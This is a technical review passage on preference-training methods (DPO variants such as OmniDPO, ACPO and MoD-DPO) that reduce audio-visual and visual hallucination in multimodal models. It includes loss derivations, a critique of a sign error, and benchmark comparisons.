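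Chaubey and colleagues describe a video's visuals and audio separately. GPT-4o writes a caption from frames sampled once per second, and an image-tagging model lists the visible objects. Audio Flamingo 3, an audio-language model, describes the sound. GPT-4o then uses these descriptions to sort objects and events by whether they are visible, audible or both. For example, a visible barking dog and a visible silent chair go into different groups.

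Simple templates turn the groups into questions, such as "Is the chair making sound in the audio?" The answer is "no" if the chair is in view but silent. The answer is also "no" when a question asks whether the source of an off-screen sound is visible. GPT-4o checks the questions and answers for consistency. The dataset has 18,112 pairs from 10,854 videos, and 45.6 percent of the pairs are requests to describe only the picture or only the sound.

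GPT-4o then writes the chosen answer from the relevant modality and the rejected answer from the other one. In one example, a dog pants on the soundtrack and the question is whether the chair is making a sound. The chosen answer says no and mentions the panting. The rejected answer says the chair is noisy and a dog can be seen barking on it. Rejected answers like this resemble the errors an omni model is likely to make. The trained model scored 80.42 percent on AVHBench when the rejected answers were drawn from the other modality, compared with 77.91 percent when they were irrelevant to the question.

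However, some of the rejected answers may be identifiable from the text alone. The rejected answer about the chair refers to what "can be seen", although the question is about sound. Another question is whether a sewing machine is visible, and the rejected answer says "We can only hear" a machine. A model could learn to reject answers that mention the wrong sense without examining the clip. Training a text-only reward model on these pairs, as in the earlier tests of image datasets, would show how common such clues are.

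Chaubey and colleagues also combine the picture from one file with the sound from another. This breaks the usual association between seeing a dog and hearing a bark, because the dog may appear with traffic noise or music. They compared three versions of the training data.

| Training clips | AVHBench (%) | CMM, present (%) | CMM, absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and picture from the same file | 76.69 | 87.6 | 85.8 |
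| Sound and picture from different files | 78.24 | 88.2 | 86.1 |
| Both kinds | 80.42 | 89.2 | 87.2 |

Mismatched clips did better than matched ones on all three measures, and a mixture did best. This may be because mismatched clips weaken false associations, while matched clips keep the training data similar to the videos the model will process in use. But Chaubey and colleagues don't give the size of each training set, so the mixture may have benefited from having more pairs. The AVHBench gain may also come partly from the task of judging whether sound and picture belong together, since training on mismatched clips exposes the model to cases where they don't. The smaller gains on CMM are therefore better evidence about hallucination.

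Adding questions that require both sound and picture changed little. The AVHBench score went from 80.42 to 80.33 percent.

### Using the model's own answers

On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the model being trained. Many preference datasets instead contain answers that people or stronger models wrote, which the trained model might almost never produce itself. The formula for the optimal model in DPO shows why this matters. For two answers A and B to the same input x,

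$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose A is an accurate 100-token description by a stronger model, and B is the trained model's own description of the same length. If the reference model gives each token of A half the probability of the corresponding token of B, then A starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than B. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 raises A's probability relative to B by a factor of only about 22,000. The optimal model would still almost never write A, although it might learn some of the facts in A and express them in its own words. A would need a reward advantage of about 6.9 to become as likely as B.

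OPA-DPO, a 2025 method, addresses this by changing the reference model. According to Liu and colleagues, a stronger model first corrects the hallucinations in existing answers. OPA-DPO then fine-tunes the target model on the data before preference training and uses the fine-tuned model as the reference. Fine-tuning makes the corrected answers more likely, although they are not strictly on-policy because another model has changed them.

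Deng and colleagues adopted this step for every method they tested. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the chosen answers from both the synthetic and the edited pairs, so different starting points don't distort their comparison of the two datasets. But because every method included the step, their results don't show how much the step helps.

Other methods also obtain answers close to the model's own. RLAIF-V samples several candidates with the same prompt and settings, changing only the random seed, which also makes the better answer harder to recognise by its style. TPO finds hallucinations topic by topic and replaces the affected parts while keeping the style consistent. BPO uses the model's response to a distorted image as the rejected answer, which should show the model's output when it can't rely on the image. By contrast, AMP ranks answers from larger models above those from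 smaller ones, so a model trained on its pairs could learn to prefer the larger models' style.

Liu and colleagues evaluated several publicly released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B alongside their own DPO run. Their comparison also includes HA-DPO, which uses GPT-4 with detailed image annotations to correct hallucinations.

| Training | Pairs | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object (%) | MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) |
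|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.5 | 2.26 | 71.8 |
| HA-DPO | 6,000 | 44.9 | 1.97 | 74.2 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 35.9 | 2.28 | 78.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 74,800 | 9.9 | 3.04 | 72.7 |
| TPO | 21,400 | 5.0 | 2.76 | 82.2 |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 6.1 | 2.83 | 81.3 |
| DPO on the SymMPO data | 21,400 | 12.9 | 2.44 | 71.3 |

OPA-DPO did well with far fewer pairs than most of the others. POVID and HA-DPO, which rely on GPT models to insert or correct hallucinations and have no comparable fine-tuning step, did much worse on Object HalBench. On-policy data may explain the difference, but the methods also differ in their images, losses and training settings. OPA-DPO, for instance, compares clean images with noisy ones and uses a reward anchor.

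The comparison between TPO and DPO on the SymMPO data is more informative, because both used the same 21,400 images and questions and started from the same model. TPO's descriptions contained an invented object less than half as often as DPO's, and its accuracy on AMBER was 10.9 points higher. Differences in training procedure may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that how the answers are written matters a great deal.

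## Losses for models that take both sound and video

To prevent cross-modal hallucination, a loss has to depend on which modality the question is about. It can reward sensitivity, meaning that the model's answer distribution changes when noise or another recording replaces that modality, and invariance, meaning that the distribution stays the same when the other modality is replaced instead.

The input-pair loss in mDPO rewards only sensitivity to the input. That can be enough for a model that takes only images and text, but it can teach a model that also takes sound to rely on the wrong input. Suppose the picture shows a silent dog and the question is whether it is barking. Training on a clean and a noisy version of the picture would make the correct answer, "no", less likely with the noisy one, although the picture has no bearing on whether the dog is making a sound.

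The picture also seems to mislead models about the sound more than the sound misleads them about the picture. Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, varied the inputs on two tasks from AVHBench. Adding video frames lowered accuracy from 76.8 to 74.0 percent on questions about sounds that the picture may falsely suggest. Adding the soundtrack raised accuracy from 61.5 to 77.2 percent on questions about objects that the soundtrack may falsely suggest. Baid and colleagues conclude that the model resists interference from sound fairly well, though the sound may still have misled it on individual questions despite the average gain.

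### OmniDPO: one comparison for each modality

The most direct extension of mDPO adds an input-pair loss for each modality. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIDPO*, make one noisy copy of the video, v′, and one of the sound, a′. If s(v, a) is the implicit reward of the chosen answer with video v and sound a, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OmniDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda_V\log\sigma\big(s(v,a)-s(v',a)\big)-\lambda_A\log\sigma\big(s(v,a)-s(v,a')\big)$$

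Both weights are 1. Each comparison changes only one input, so the missing partition functions raise the same theoretical problem as in mDPO.

The response pairs also teach the model to use the soundtrack. An audio-language model describes the sound of a clip, and a vision-language model writes the chosen answer to a question from the video frames and this description. The same vision-language model writes the rejected answer from the frames alone. In one example, the chosen answer is that a band is singing for a music video, and the rejected answer is that the band is posing silently for a photoshoot. The dataset has 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in the conference version of *OMNIDPO* that two annotators reviewed every example and removed faulty ones.

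The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Omni, including runs with only one of the two input comparisons. The last two columns give accuracy on CMM questions whose correct answer is "no", first for sound-only clips and then for clips with both sound and picture.

| Training | False sights (%) | False sounds (%) | CMM, sound only, absent (%) | CMM, sound and picture, absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 90.5 |
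| DPO | 71.7 | 68.7 | 79.5 | 93.5 |
| Sound comparison only | 80.9 | 76.7 | 82.5 | 93.5 |
| Video comparison only | 82.4 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| OmniDPO | 84.4 | 77.5 | 83.5 | 94.5 |

Training only on the video comparison made the model much worse at correctly saying that something was absent. Its accuracy fell by 15 points on clips with sound alone and by 24.5 points on clips with both sound and video. This is good evidence that a loss for one modality can damage a model's use of another. Adding the sound comparison reversed these drops.

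The accuracy figures don't show whether OmniDPO made the model better at telling present things from absent ones or just more inclined to say "no". The untrained model said "yes" to 81 percent of the questions about false sounds, although about half of the correct answers are "no". A measure from signal detection theory can separate these two changes:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here H is the share of present objects or sounds that the model reports, F is the share of absent ones that it reports, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A model that guesses has a d′ of zero, whatever its preference for "yes" or "no". (This assumes that the model's internal evidence follows two normal curves with equal spread, which is only an approximation.)

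The published scores imply that OmniDPO raised d′ from 1.45 to 2.09 on false sights, so the model got better at judging what was visible. On false sounds, d′ was 1.90 before training and 1.89 after it. The ten-point gain in accuracy there is about what we would expect if the model had only become more likely to answer "no". That gain may still be useful, but it's weaker evidence that the model got better at judging what was audible.

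OmniDPO helped less with MiniCPM-o 2.6, another omni model. Accuracy on false sights was 74.65 percent before training, 76.07 percent after DPO and 76.85 percent after OmniDPO. Accuracy on false sounds was 72.80, 74.73 and 76.68 percent, respectively.

Ordinary DPO produced most of the gain on CMM as a whole, raising Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on absent objects and sounds from 70.2 to 73.3 percent. OmniDPO raised it to 74.7 percent. Chen and colleagues' table shows small exceptions to their claim that OmniDPO improves every category of the test. For instance, MiniCPM-o's accuracy on absent items fell from 34.5 to 32.5 percent in the category that tests over-reliance on sound. In one of their examples, the model misread a map on which roads look like rivers, both before and after training. They attribute this error to the starting model's limited vision, which a preference loss does little to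 change.

### Audio-contrastive preference optimization

Baid and colleagues criticise OmniDPO's use of noise because a noisy soundtrack still broadly matches its video. The model therefore never trains on a video that suggests one sound while the soundtrack contains another. Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimization (ACPO), replaces the soundtrack with one from a different clip. It focuses on cases where the model reports sounds that aren't in the soundtrack.

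They start from 5,000 captioned clips in VALOR, a dataset of videos with sound. GPT-5 splits each caption into a part about what is visible and a part about what is audible. If clip A shows a police car and clip B contains birdsong, the swapped input has the video of A and the sound of B. Two kinds of pair then use it:

- **Attribution pairs** ask what the model hears in the swapped clip. The chosen answer describes the birdsong, and the rejected answer describes the police car.
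- **Sensitivity pairs** keep the full caption of clip A and compare it under two inputs. The chosen input is the original clip, and the rejected input is the same video with the birdsong.

The first kind uses the response-pair loss and the second the input-pair loss.

The attribution pairs have a weakness that Baid and colleagues don't discuss. The rejected answer is always a visual description given in reply to a question about sound, so the model could learn to reject it from the text alone, for example because it mentions a colour. A harder pair would reject the caption of clip A's original soundtrack, such as "a siren is wailing". Both answers would then describe sounds, and the model would have to use the audio to choose between them.

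The sensitivity pairs guard against this shortcut because the wording is identical on both sides. But swapping the soundtrack makes only the audible part of the caption false, while the loss lowers the probability of the whole caption, including the correct description of the police car.

Baid and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA2-7B-AV, an open model that takes video and sound, and updated only the layer that projects audio features into the language model. The training data was 60 percent ACPO pairs and 40 percent pairs of the kinds used in OmniDPO. They compared the result with DPO, ordinary fine-tuning on captions, and their own implementation of OmniDPO. The CMM columns cover questions that test over-reliance on vision. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches a reference caption, and here the captions describe the sound in clips with swapped soundtracks. d′ is calculated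 from the published precision and recall.

| Training | False sounds (%) | d′, false sounds | CMM, present (%) | CMM, absent (%) | CIDEr, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 1.44 | 82.0 | 64.5 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on captions | 76.2 | 1.46 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 16.9 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 1.55 | 82.5 | 72.0 | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4 | 1.58 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 18.9 |
| ACPO | 79.9 | 1.68 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 30.6 |

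ACPO had the highest accuracy and the highest d′ on false sounds, so its advantage doesn't come only from answering "no" more often. However, it led OmniDPO by just 0.2 points across all AVHBench questions (78.8 to 78.6 percent).

The captioning result is larger and harder to explain by a preference for one answer. When the sound and the picture came from different clips, the trained model's captions matched the reference for the actual sound much more closely than any other method's. Part of the gain may come from style, since language models produced both the training captions and the references by splitting joint captions into visible and audible parts. Baid and colleagues checked a tenth of the reference captions by hand and found 95 percent of those accurate.

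The improvement came with slightly worse descriptions of the picture. On unaltered clips, the CIDEr score for visual captions fell from 28.5 to 27.6. When prompted to describe both picture and sound in one example, the ACPO model mentioned crinkling plastic but left out the sandwich inside it. Every method also missed the brief clink of a coin behind speech.

Baid and colleagues then trained on each kind of pair separately. Attribution pairs worked best when the new sound was very unlike the original, and worst when the sound was not swapped, which lets the model guess the sound from the picture. Sensitivity pairs worked best when the two sounds were similar, as expected of hard negatives. But both runs with only sensitivity pairs left the model less accurate on false sights than it was before training, which suggests that it had started to rely too much on sound. OmniDPO's video comparison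 did the opposite damage when used alone.

With the same pairs, Qwen2.5-Omni improved from 66.7 to 69.3 percent on false sounds, and video-SALMONN-2, another model for video with sound, improved from 63.2 to 68.8 percent. Baid and colleagues' comparison includes no DPO results for these two models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the swapped soundtracks.

### MoD-DPO: putting both properties into the objective

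Neither OmniDPO nor ACPO has a term for invariance. Chaubey and colleagues add one, together with a term for sensitivity, to the RLHF objective from which DPO is derived. For a question q about the picture, their method, MoD-DPO, maximises

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\,r(v,a,q,y)&-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid v,a,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid v,a,q)\big)\\&-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid v,a,q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid v,a',q)\big)\\&+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid v,a,q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid v',a,q)\big)\end{aligned}$$

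The first line is the usual objective. For a question about the picture, the second line penalises the model if corrupting the sound changes its answers, and the third rewards it if corrupting the picture changes them. For a question about sound, the two corrupted inputs are swapped.

The published settings are β = 0.1, β_inv = 0.02 and β_sens = 0.05. Chaubey and colleagues keep the invariance weight lower because the other modality is sometimes useful, as when a bark helps confirm that a dog is in the video. For questions that need both sound and video, they drop the invariance term and corrupt both inputs.

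The model appears on both sides of the two new KL terms, which rules out the simple solution used for DPO. Chaubey and colleagues therefore treat the outputs for the corrupted inputs as fixed during each training step. Let p(y) be the probability to solve for, p_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and p_a′(y) and p_v′(y) the fixed probabilities with corrupted sound and corrupted video. Differentiating with respect to p(y), with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to one, gives

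$$r-\beta\Big(\log\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+1\Big)-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\Big(\log\frac{p}{p_{a'}}+1\Big)+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\Big(\log\frac{p}{p_{v'}}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Collecting the terms in log p and solving gives the optimal model:

$$p^*(y)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\tau}\Big)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\,p_{a'}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}/\tau}\,p_{v'}(y)^{-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}/\tau},\qquad \tau=\beta+\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$$

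Answers that remain likely without the sound become more likely, and answers that remain likely without the picture become less likely.

Suppose a dog barks off screen and the question is whether a dog is visible. The reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. That probability is 0.2 with the sound corrupted and 0.9 with the picture corrupted, because the bark is then the only usable evidence. Even if both answers had the same reward, the formula would lower the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.2.

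This solution is a maximum only if τ is positive. Apart from terms linear in p, the objective equals −τ Σ p log p, which is strictly concave for τ > 0. If β_sens exceeded β + β_inv, the objective would be convex, the formula would give its minimum, and the best model would put all its probability on one answer. With the published values of β and β_inv, β_sens must therefore stay below 0.12.

Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss. Write D for the log of the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's, under the model in training and with clean inputs. D_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, and D_a′ and D_v′ are the quantities for the trained model with corrupted sound and corrupted video. Then

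$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MoD}}=-\log\sigma(M),\qquad M=\tau D-\beta D_{\mathrm{ref}}-\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}D_{a'}+\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}D_{v'}$$

The normalising term cancels because both answers share the same clean and corrupted inputs. MoD-DPO therefore avoids the theoretical objection to input-pair losses, but its derivation depends on treating the corrupted outputs as fixed.

### The sign error in τ

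The first version of the MoD-DPO paper defines τ as β + β_inv + β_sens, which is 0.17 with the published settings, but differentiation gives β + β_inv − β_sens, which is 0.07. The second version, from March 2026, has the correct sign next to the loss and in the appendix but keeps the plus sign next to the formula for the optimal model. The paper's published conference supplement also has the correct sign.

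A simple case confirms the correction. If every answer has the same reward and corruption changes nothing, the optimal model should equal the reference model. With τ = 0.07, it does, because the three exponents in the formula (1.43, 0.29 and −0.71) add up to 1. With τ = 0.17, they add up to 0.41, so the formula would give a flatter distribution than the reference model's.

It's unclear which value of τ the experiments used, because Chaubey and colleagues list only the other weights. The main scores for the full method are the same in the supplement with the old sign and the one with the corrected sign, so the correction doesn't seem to have involved new training runs. The code may have had the right sign all along, or the published results may come from a loss that differs from the derivation.

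### Which pairs gain weight

Chaubey and colleagues block gradients through the corrupted inputs. Only D changes the model directly, and the gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MoD}}=-\tau\,\sigma(-M)\,\nabla D$$

Each step therefore moves the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in the same directions as ordinary DPO. The corruption terms only change the weight of each pair, as the guidance in V-DPO does. OmniDPO's loss, by contrast, directly lowers the probability of the chosen answer given noisy inputs.

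With the correct τ, the margin can be rearranged as

$$M=\beta(D-D_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}(D-D_{a'})-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}(D-D_{v'})$$

The first part is the DPO margin. A pair gains weight when the sum of the other two parts is negative. The following table gives invented examples for a question about the picture at the start of training, when D equals D_ref. In every example, D is 10 and ordinary DPO would give each pair a weight of 0.5.

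| Effect of the clean inputs | D_a′ | D_v′ | Weight, τ = 0.07 | Weight, τ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input affects the preference | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| The picture favours the chosen answer | 10 | −10 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| The picture favours the rejected answer | 10 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| The sound favours the chosen answer | −10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The sound favours the rejected answer | 30 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

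As intended, the invariance term gives more weight to pairs in which the sound misleads the model about the picture, and less to pairs in which the sound happens to help.

The sensitivity term is harder to justify because it gives extra weight to pairs in which the model already uses the picture correctly. If the model ignores the picture, D_v′ equals D and the term has no effect. If the model misreads the picture, the pair loses weight. The term therefore offers little to a model that has not yet learned to use the picture. One defence is that it keeps useful pairs active after ordinary DPO would have reduced their weight.

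Using the wrong τ adds 0.10 × D to every margin. This lowers the weight of pairs that the model already orders correctly and raises the weight of pairs that it orders wrongly, regardless of the corrupted inputs. If the code used 0.17, some of MoD-DPO's gains could come from this unplanned focus on difficult pairs.

### The language-prior penalty

MoD-DPO++ penalizes answers that are likely from the text alone. For an answer y to a question q, Chaubey and colleagues add a reward of −log π_text(y | q) with a weight of γ = 0.05, where π_text is the reference model without sound or video. The effect depends on where the penalty enters the derivation, and the paper is inconsistent about this.

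Let T be the log of π_text's probability for the chosen answer divided by its probability for the rejected one. T is negative when the language prior favours the rejected answer. There are three possible versions of the loss:

| Position of the penalty | Loss | Weight when T = −20 and M = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the sigmoid, as in the printed loss | −log σ(M) − γT | 0.50 |
| Added to the reward after solving for it | −log σ(M − γT) | 0.27 |
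| Added to the reward in the original objective | −log σ(M + γT) | 0.73 |

The first version has no effect on training. The text-only model is frozen, so γT is a constant with no gradient. (If the model were trainable, minimising this loss would make the chosen answer more likely from the text alone, which is the opposite of the aim.)

The second version follows the paper's formula for the total reward. It gives less weight to pairs in which the language prior favours the rejected answer. But the prior is wrong in those pairs, so they seem the most useful for training the model to resist it.

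The third version does the reverse. The model maximises the preference reward plus the penalty, so the preference reward in the Bradley-Terry model is the total minus the penalty, and γT enters with a plus sign. The optimal model gains a factor of π_text(y | q)^(−γ/τ), which lowers the probability of answers that are likely from the text alone. This version matches the stated purpose best, but neither the reward formula nor the printed loss gives it.

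The paper and its supplement don't make clear which version Chaubey and colleagues implemented. They report slightly better results with the penalty. If they used the printed loss, the improvement must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. The code may instead have put the penalty inside the sigmoid, but the penalty's sign can't be determined from the results.

### Results on cross-modal hallucination

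Chaubey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni (7 billion parameters) and MiniCPM-o 2.6 (8 billion) on their own preference data, using DPO, OmniDPO and both versions of MoD-DPO. In the matching task, the model has to determine whether the sound and picture belong together.

| Model and training | False sights (%) | False sounds (%) | Matching (%) | CMM, present (%) | CMM, absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
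| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.15 | 77.38 | 54.69 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| + DPO | 84.39 | 79.68 | 59.32 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| + OmniDPO | 85.34 | 80.77 | 61.50 | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| + MoD-DPO++ | 88.19 | 83.40 | 69.68 | 89.2 | 87.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 83.36 | 74.54 | 54.26 | 85.6 | 80.4 |
| + DPO | 82.91 | 78.86 | 54.56 | 85.2 | 80.3 |
| + OmniDPO | 84.96 | 75.39 | 56.86 | 86.4 | 80.6 |
| + MoD-DPO++ | 87.26 | 79.49 | 60.66 | 88.3 | 83.6 |

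MoD-DPO++ has the highest score in every column for both models. (The 78.86 for MiniCPM-o after DPO is probably a misprint for 75.86, the average of its scores on present and absent sounds.) The largest gain is on the matching task, which doesn't test for hallucination. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled nearly every clip as mismatched and correctly identified only 9.8 percent of the matching ones. MoD-DPO++ raised this to 43.3 percent, which is still less than half.

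Accuracy on false sights and false sounds also combines two abilities. The paper calls accuracy on present items "precision" and accuracy on absent items "recall", but the supplement doesn't define these terms in the usual way. The Qwen2.5-Omni results below use the supplement's definitions.

| Training | Visible objects confirmed (%) | False sights denied (%) | d′, sights | Audible sounds confirmed (%) | False sounds denied (%) | d′, sounds |
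|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.76 | 91.55 | 2.11 | 94.93 | 59.83 | 1.89 |
| DPO | 75.44 | 93.30 | 2.19 | 93.53 | 65.85 | 1.92 |
| OmniDPO | 75.61 | 95.06 | 2.34 | 86.36 | 75.19 | 1.78 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 86.35 | 90.02 | 2.38 | 93.82 | 72.98 | 2.15 |

MoD-DPO++ made the model slightly more likely to report objects that weren't visible, and its higher accuracy came from recognising more of the objects that were. But it did reduce hallucinated sounds. The model correctly denied absent sounds 73.0 percent of the time, up from 59.8 percent, and recognised real sounds almost as often as before.

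OmniDPO denied more false sights and sounds than MoD-DPO++, but it also denied many more real ones. Its behaviour could be preferable if reporting something false is much worse than missing something real. The methods are nearly level on sights when compared by d′, a measure of how well a model tells real from false, but MoD-DPO++ is clearly better on sounds.

The results for MiniCPM-o favour MoD-DPO++ more clearly. The model trained with MoD-DPO++ denied 85.6 percent of false sights and 76.6 percent of false sounds, compared with 83.8 and 70.2 percent for OmniDPO. Its d′ on sounds was 1.66, compared with 1.36 for the untrained model and 1.39 for OmniDPO.

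On CMM, Qwen2.5-Omni improved most in the category that tests over-reliance on vision. Its accuracy on absent items in that category was 67.7 percent before training, 63.5 percent after DPO, 69.9 percent after OmniDPO and 75.1 percent after MoD-DPO++. Ordinary DPO lowered its accuracy even though the rejected answers in the training data came from the irrelevant modality.

### How fair the comparison with OmniDPO is

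Most training questions in MoD-DPO's data concern one modality, while OmniDPO's original data consisted of requests to describe clips with both sound and picture. Chaubey and colleagues list four forward passes through the trained model per pair for OmniDPO. Two would cover the chosen and rejected answers with the clean clip, and the other two would cover the chosen answer with corrupted sound and with corrupted video, so they appear to have applied both input comparisons to every question. On a question about sound, the video comparison would then have rewarded the model for relying on the picture.

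This may explain why OmniDPO's d′ on sounds fell below the untrained model's. A better baseline would compare only the relevant input, which would show whether MoD-DPO gains from its invariance term or simply from distinguishing between the two kinds of question. Chaubey and colleagues also trained DPO and OmniDPO for four passes through the data but MoD-DPO++ for only one, to keep the computing budgets comparable.

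OmniDPO's benefit varies greatly between papers, partly because the starting scores do. On both false sights and false sounds, Chen and colleagues report a score for Qwen2.5-Omni before preference training that is about ten points lower than the one Chaubey and colleagues report. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OmniDPO raised the score only to about the level at which the model started in the other paper. Scores on these tasks can therefore change by about ten points without any preference training, possibly because of differences in prompts, video sampling or the handling of answers.

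### What each part of MoD-DPO++ contributes

Chaubey and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni with some of the loss terms removed. The AVHBench score is again the average over the three tasks. The DPO row comes from the main comparison, so its model trained for longer than the others.

| Terms in the loss | AVHBench (%) | CMM, present (%) | CMM, absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.07 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
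| DPO | 74.46 | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| Sensitivity only | 77.02 | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| Invariance only | 76.04 | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| Sensitivity and invariance (MoD-DPO) | 79.74 | 88.8 | 86.2 |
| Language-prior penalty only | 73.88 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| All three (MoD-DPO++) | 80.42 | 89.2 | 87.2 |

The two corruption terms account for most of the improvement over DPO, and using both works better than using either alone. The sensitivity term helps as much as the invariance term, which is somewhat surprising because it mainly favours pairs on which the model already uses the right modality. The ablation lacks a run of the same training length with all three terms off, which would isolate their effect from that of ordinary preference training.

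The language-prior penalty matters less. Adding it to MoD-DPO raised the AVHBench average by 0.68 points and accuracy on absent items in CMM by 1.0 point. The penalty alone gave a lower AVHBench score than DPO, although with less training.

Chaubey and colleagues argue that the penalty reduces reliance on language, citing the fact that it helps most in CMM's language-dominance category. The evidence is mixed. On MiniCPM-o, that category improved most, by 1.4 points on both present and absent items. On Qwen2.5-Omni, it improved by 1.0 points on present items and 0.7 on absent items, while the category for spurious links between sound and language improved by 0.4 and 2.6. Each figure is based on about 200 questions, so a difference of one point is about two answers.

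A more direct test is whether training produced the two properties in the objective. Chaubey and colleagues report that corrupting the relevant modality shifted the likelihood of an answer by −1.50 before training and −2.48 after. For the irrelevant modality, the shift shrank from −1.09 to −0.25. Both changes are in the intended direction, even though no gradient passed through the corrupted inputs. The reweighting may not explain the whole effect, because the rejected answers describe the irrelevant modality, and learning to avoid them could also reduce that modality's influence.

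## Do the gains carry over to data and tasks unlike the training set?

Preference training can improve a model's answers to questions like those in the training set without improving anything else. A test can differ from the training data in several ways:

- It has new items in a familiar form, such as new clips from the same collection with the same question templates.
- It takes its images or sounds from new sources, such as optical illusions instead of everyday photographs.
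- It corrupts the input in a new way, such as with blur when the model trained on noise.
- It requires a new ability, such as following the order of events when training only asked whether objects were present.
- It concerns a new modality, such as sound when the training pairs concerned only pictures.

If the gains carry over to one kind of unfamiliar data or task, that is only weak evidence that they will carry over to other kinds. A separately created benchmark may also be more similar to the training set than it seems.

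### How closely AVHBench resembles the training data

MoD-DPO's gains on hallucinated sights and sounds in AVHBench are mostly gains on new items that resemble its training data. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) took the clips in *AVHBench* from the test splits of two collections, VALOR and AudioCaps. Chaubey and colleagues took about 55 percent of the MoD-DPO training pairs from the validation splits of the same two collections, and the rest from a third, MSR-VTT. The separate splits should keep the test clips out of training, but the model still trained on clips of the same kind.

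The questions match even more closely. AVHBench asks "Is {object} making sound in the audio?" and "Is {object} visible in the video?", and the MoD-DPO training templates differ from these only by the word "the". Just over half of the training pairs use such questions. Both datasets also come from similar pipelines, in which the same image-tagging model lists the visible objects and a GPT-4 model sorts them into the same five categories, such as silent objects in view. Both include clips with swapped soundtracks, which make up 1,030 of AVHBench's 2,136 videos. People checked the AVHBench questions, though, while GPT-4o checked the training questions.

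This overlap can't by itself explain why MoD-DPO beat ordinary DPO, since both methods trained on the same pairs. But it means the two were compared where the training data most closely matched the test. Kim and colleagues also improved a model's AVHBench results by fine-tuning it on data from their own pipeline, without a preference loss, so training on this kind of material can evidently help.

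Tuning is another possible source of overlap. Chaubey and colleagues tuned the weights of MoD-DPO's loss terms, and the tuning results they report are scores on AVHBench and CMM, the same tests they use to compare the methods. The choice of weights matters, since performance deteriorated significantly when the invariance weight went above its published value of 0.02. Unless they tuned the competing methods in the same way, MoD-DPO has an advantage that might not carry over to other tests.

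AVHBench's matching task, on which MoD-DPO gained most, is better evidence that the gains carry over, because the main training set has no questions about whether the sound and the picture belong together. The model therefore seems to have applied what it learned to a new kind of question, although it had trained on many clips with swapped soundtracks.

The ACPO results have a similar limitation. Baid and colleagues trained on 5,000 VALOR clips and took their captioning test clips from AVHBench. Their largest gain, on captions for clips with swapped soundtracks, therefore involved a familiar source and a familiar manipulation. They repeated the training with three models, which is evidence that the method works on other models but not that it works on other data.

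### Three losses trained on the same images

The SymMPO paper has a cleaner comparison for images. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 images and questions from the public datasets VQA v2, COCO and TextVQA. The table gives accuracy on HallusionBench and MMStar, and the two error rates on Object HalBench.

| Model and training | HallusionBench (%) | MMStar (%) | Descriptions with an invented object (%) | Mentioned objects that are invented (%) |
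|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 41.71 | 33.3 | 56.5 | 27.9 |
| 7B, DPO | 40.21 | 33.4 | 12.9 | 8.8 |
| 7B, mDPO | 42.78 | 34.2 | 19.9 | 10.1 |
| 7B, SymMPO | 44.28 | 34.8 | 19.5 | 9.7 |
| 13B, untrained | 43.48 | 33.1 | 51.2 | 25.1 |
| 13B, DPO | 39.50 | 33.0 | 15.4 | 8.5 |
| 13B, mDPO | 39.85 | 35.0 | 20.9 | 10.8 |
| 13B, SymMPO | 44.55 | 35.2 | 20.4 | 10.0 |

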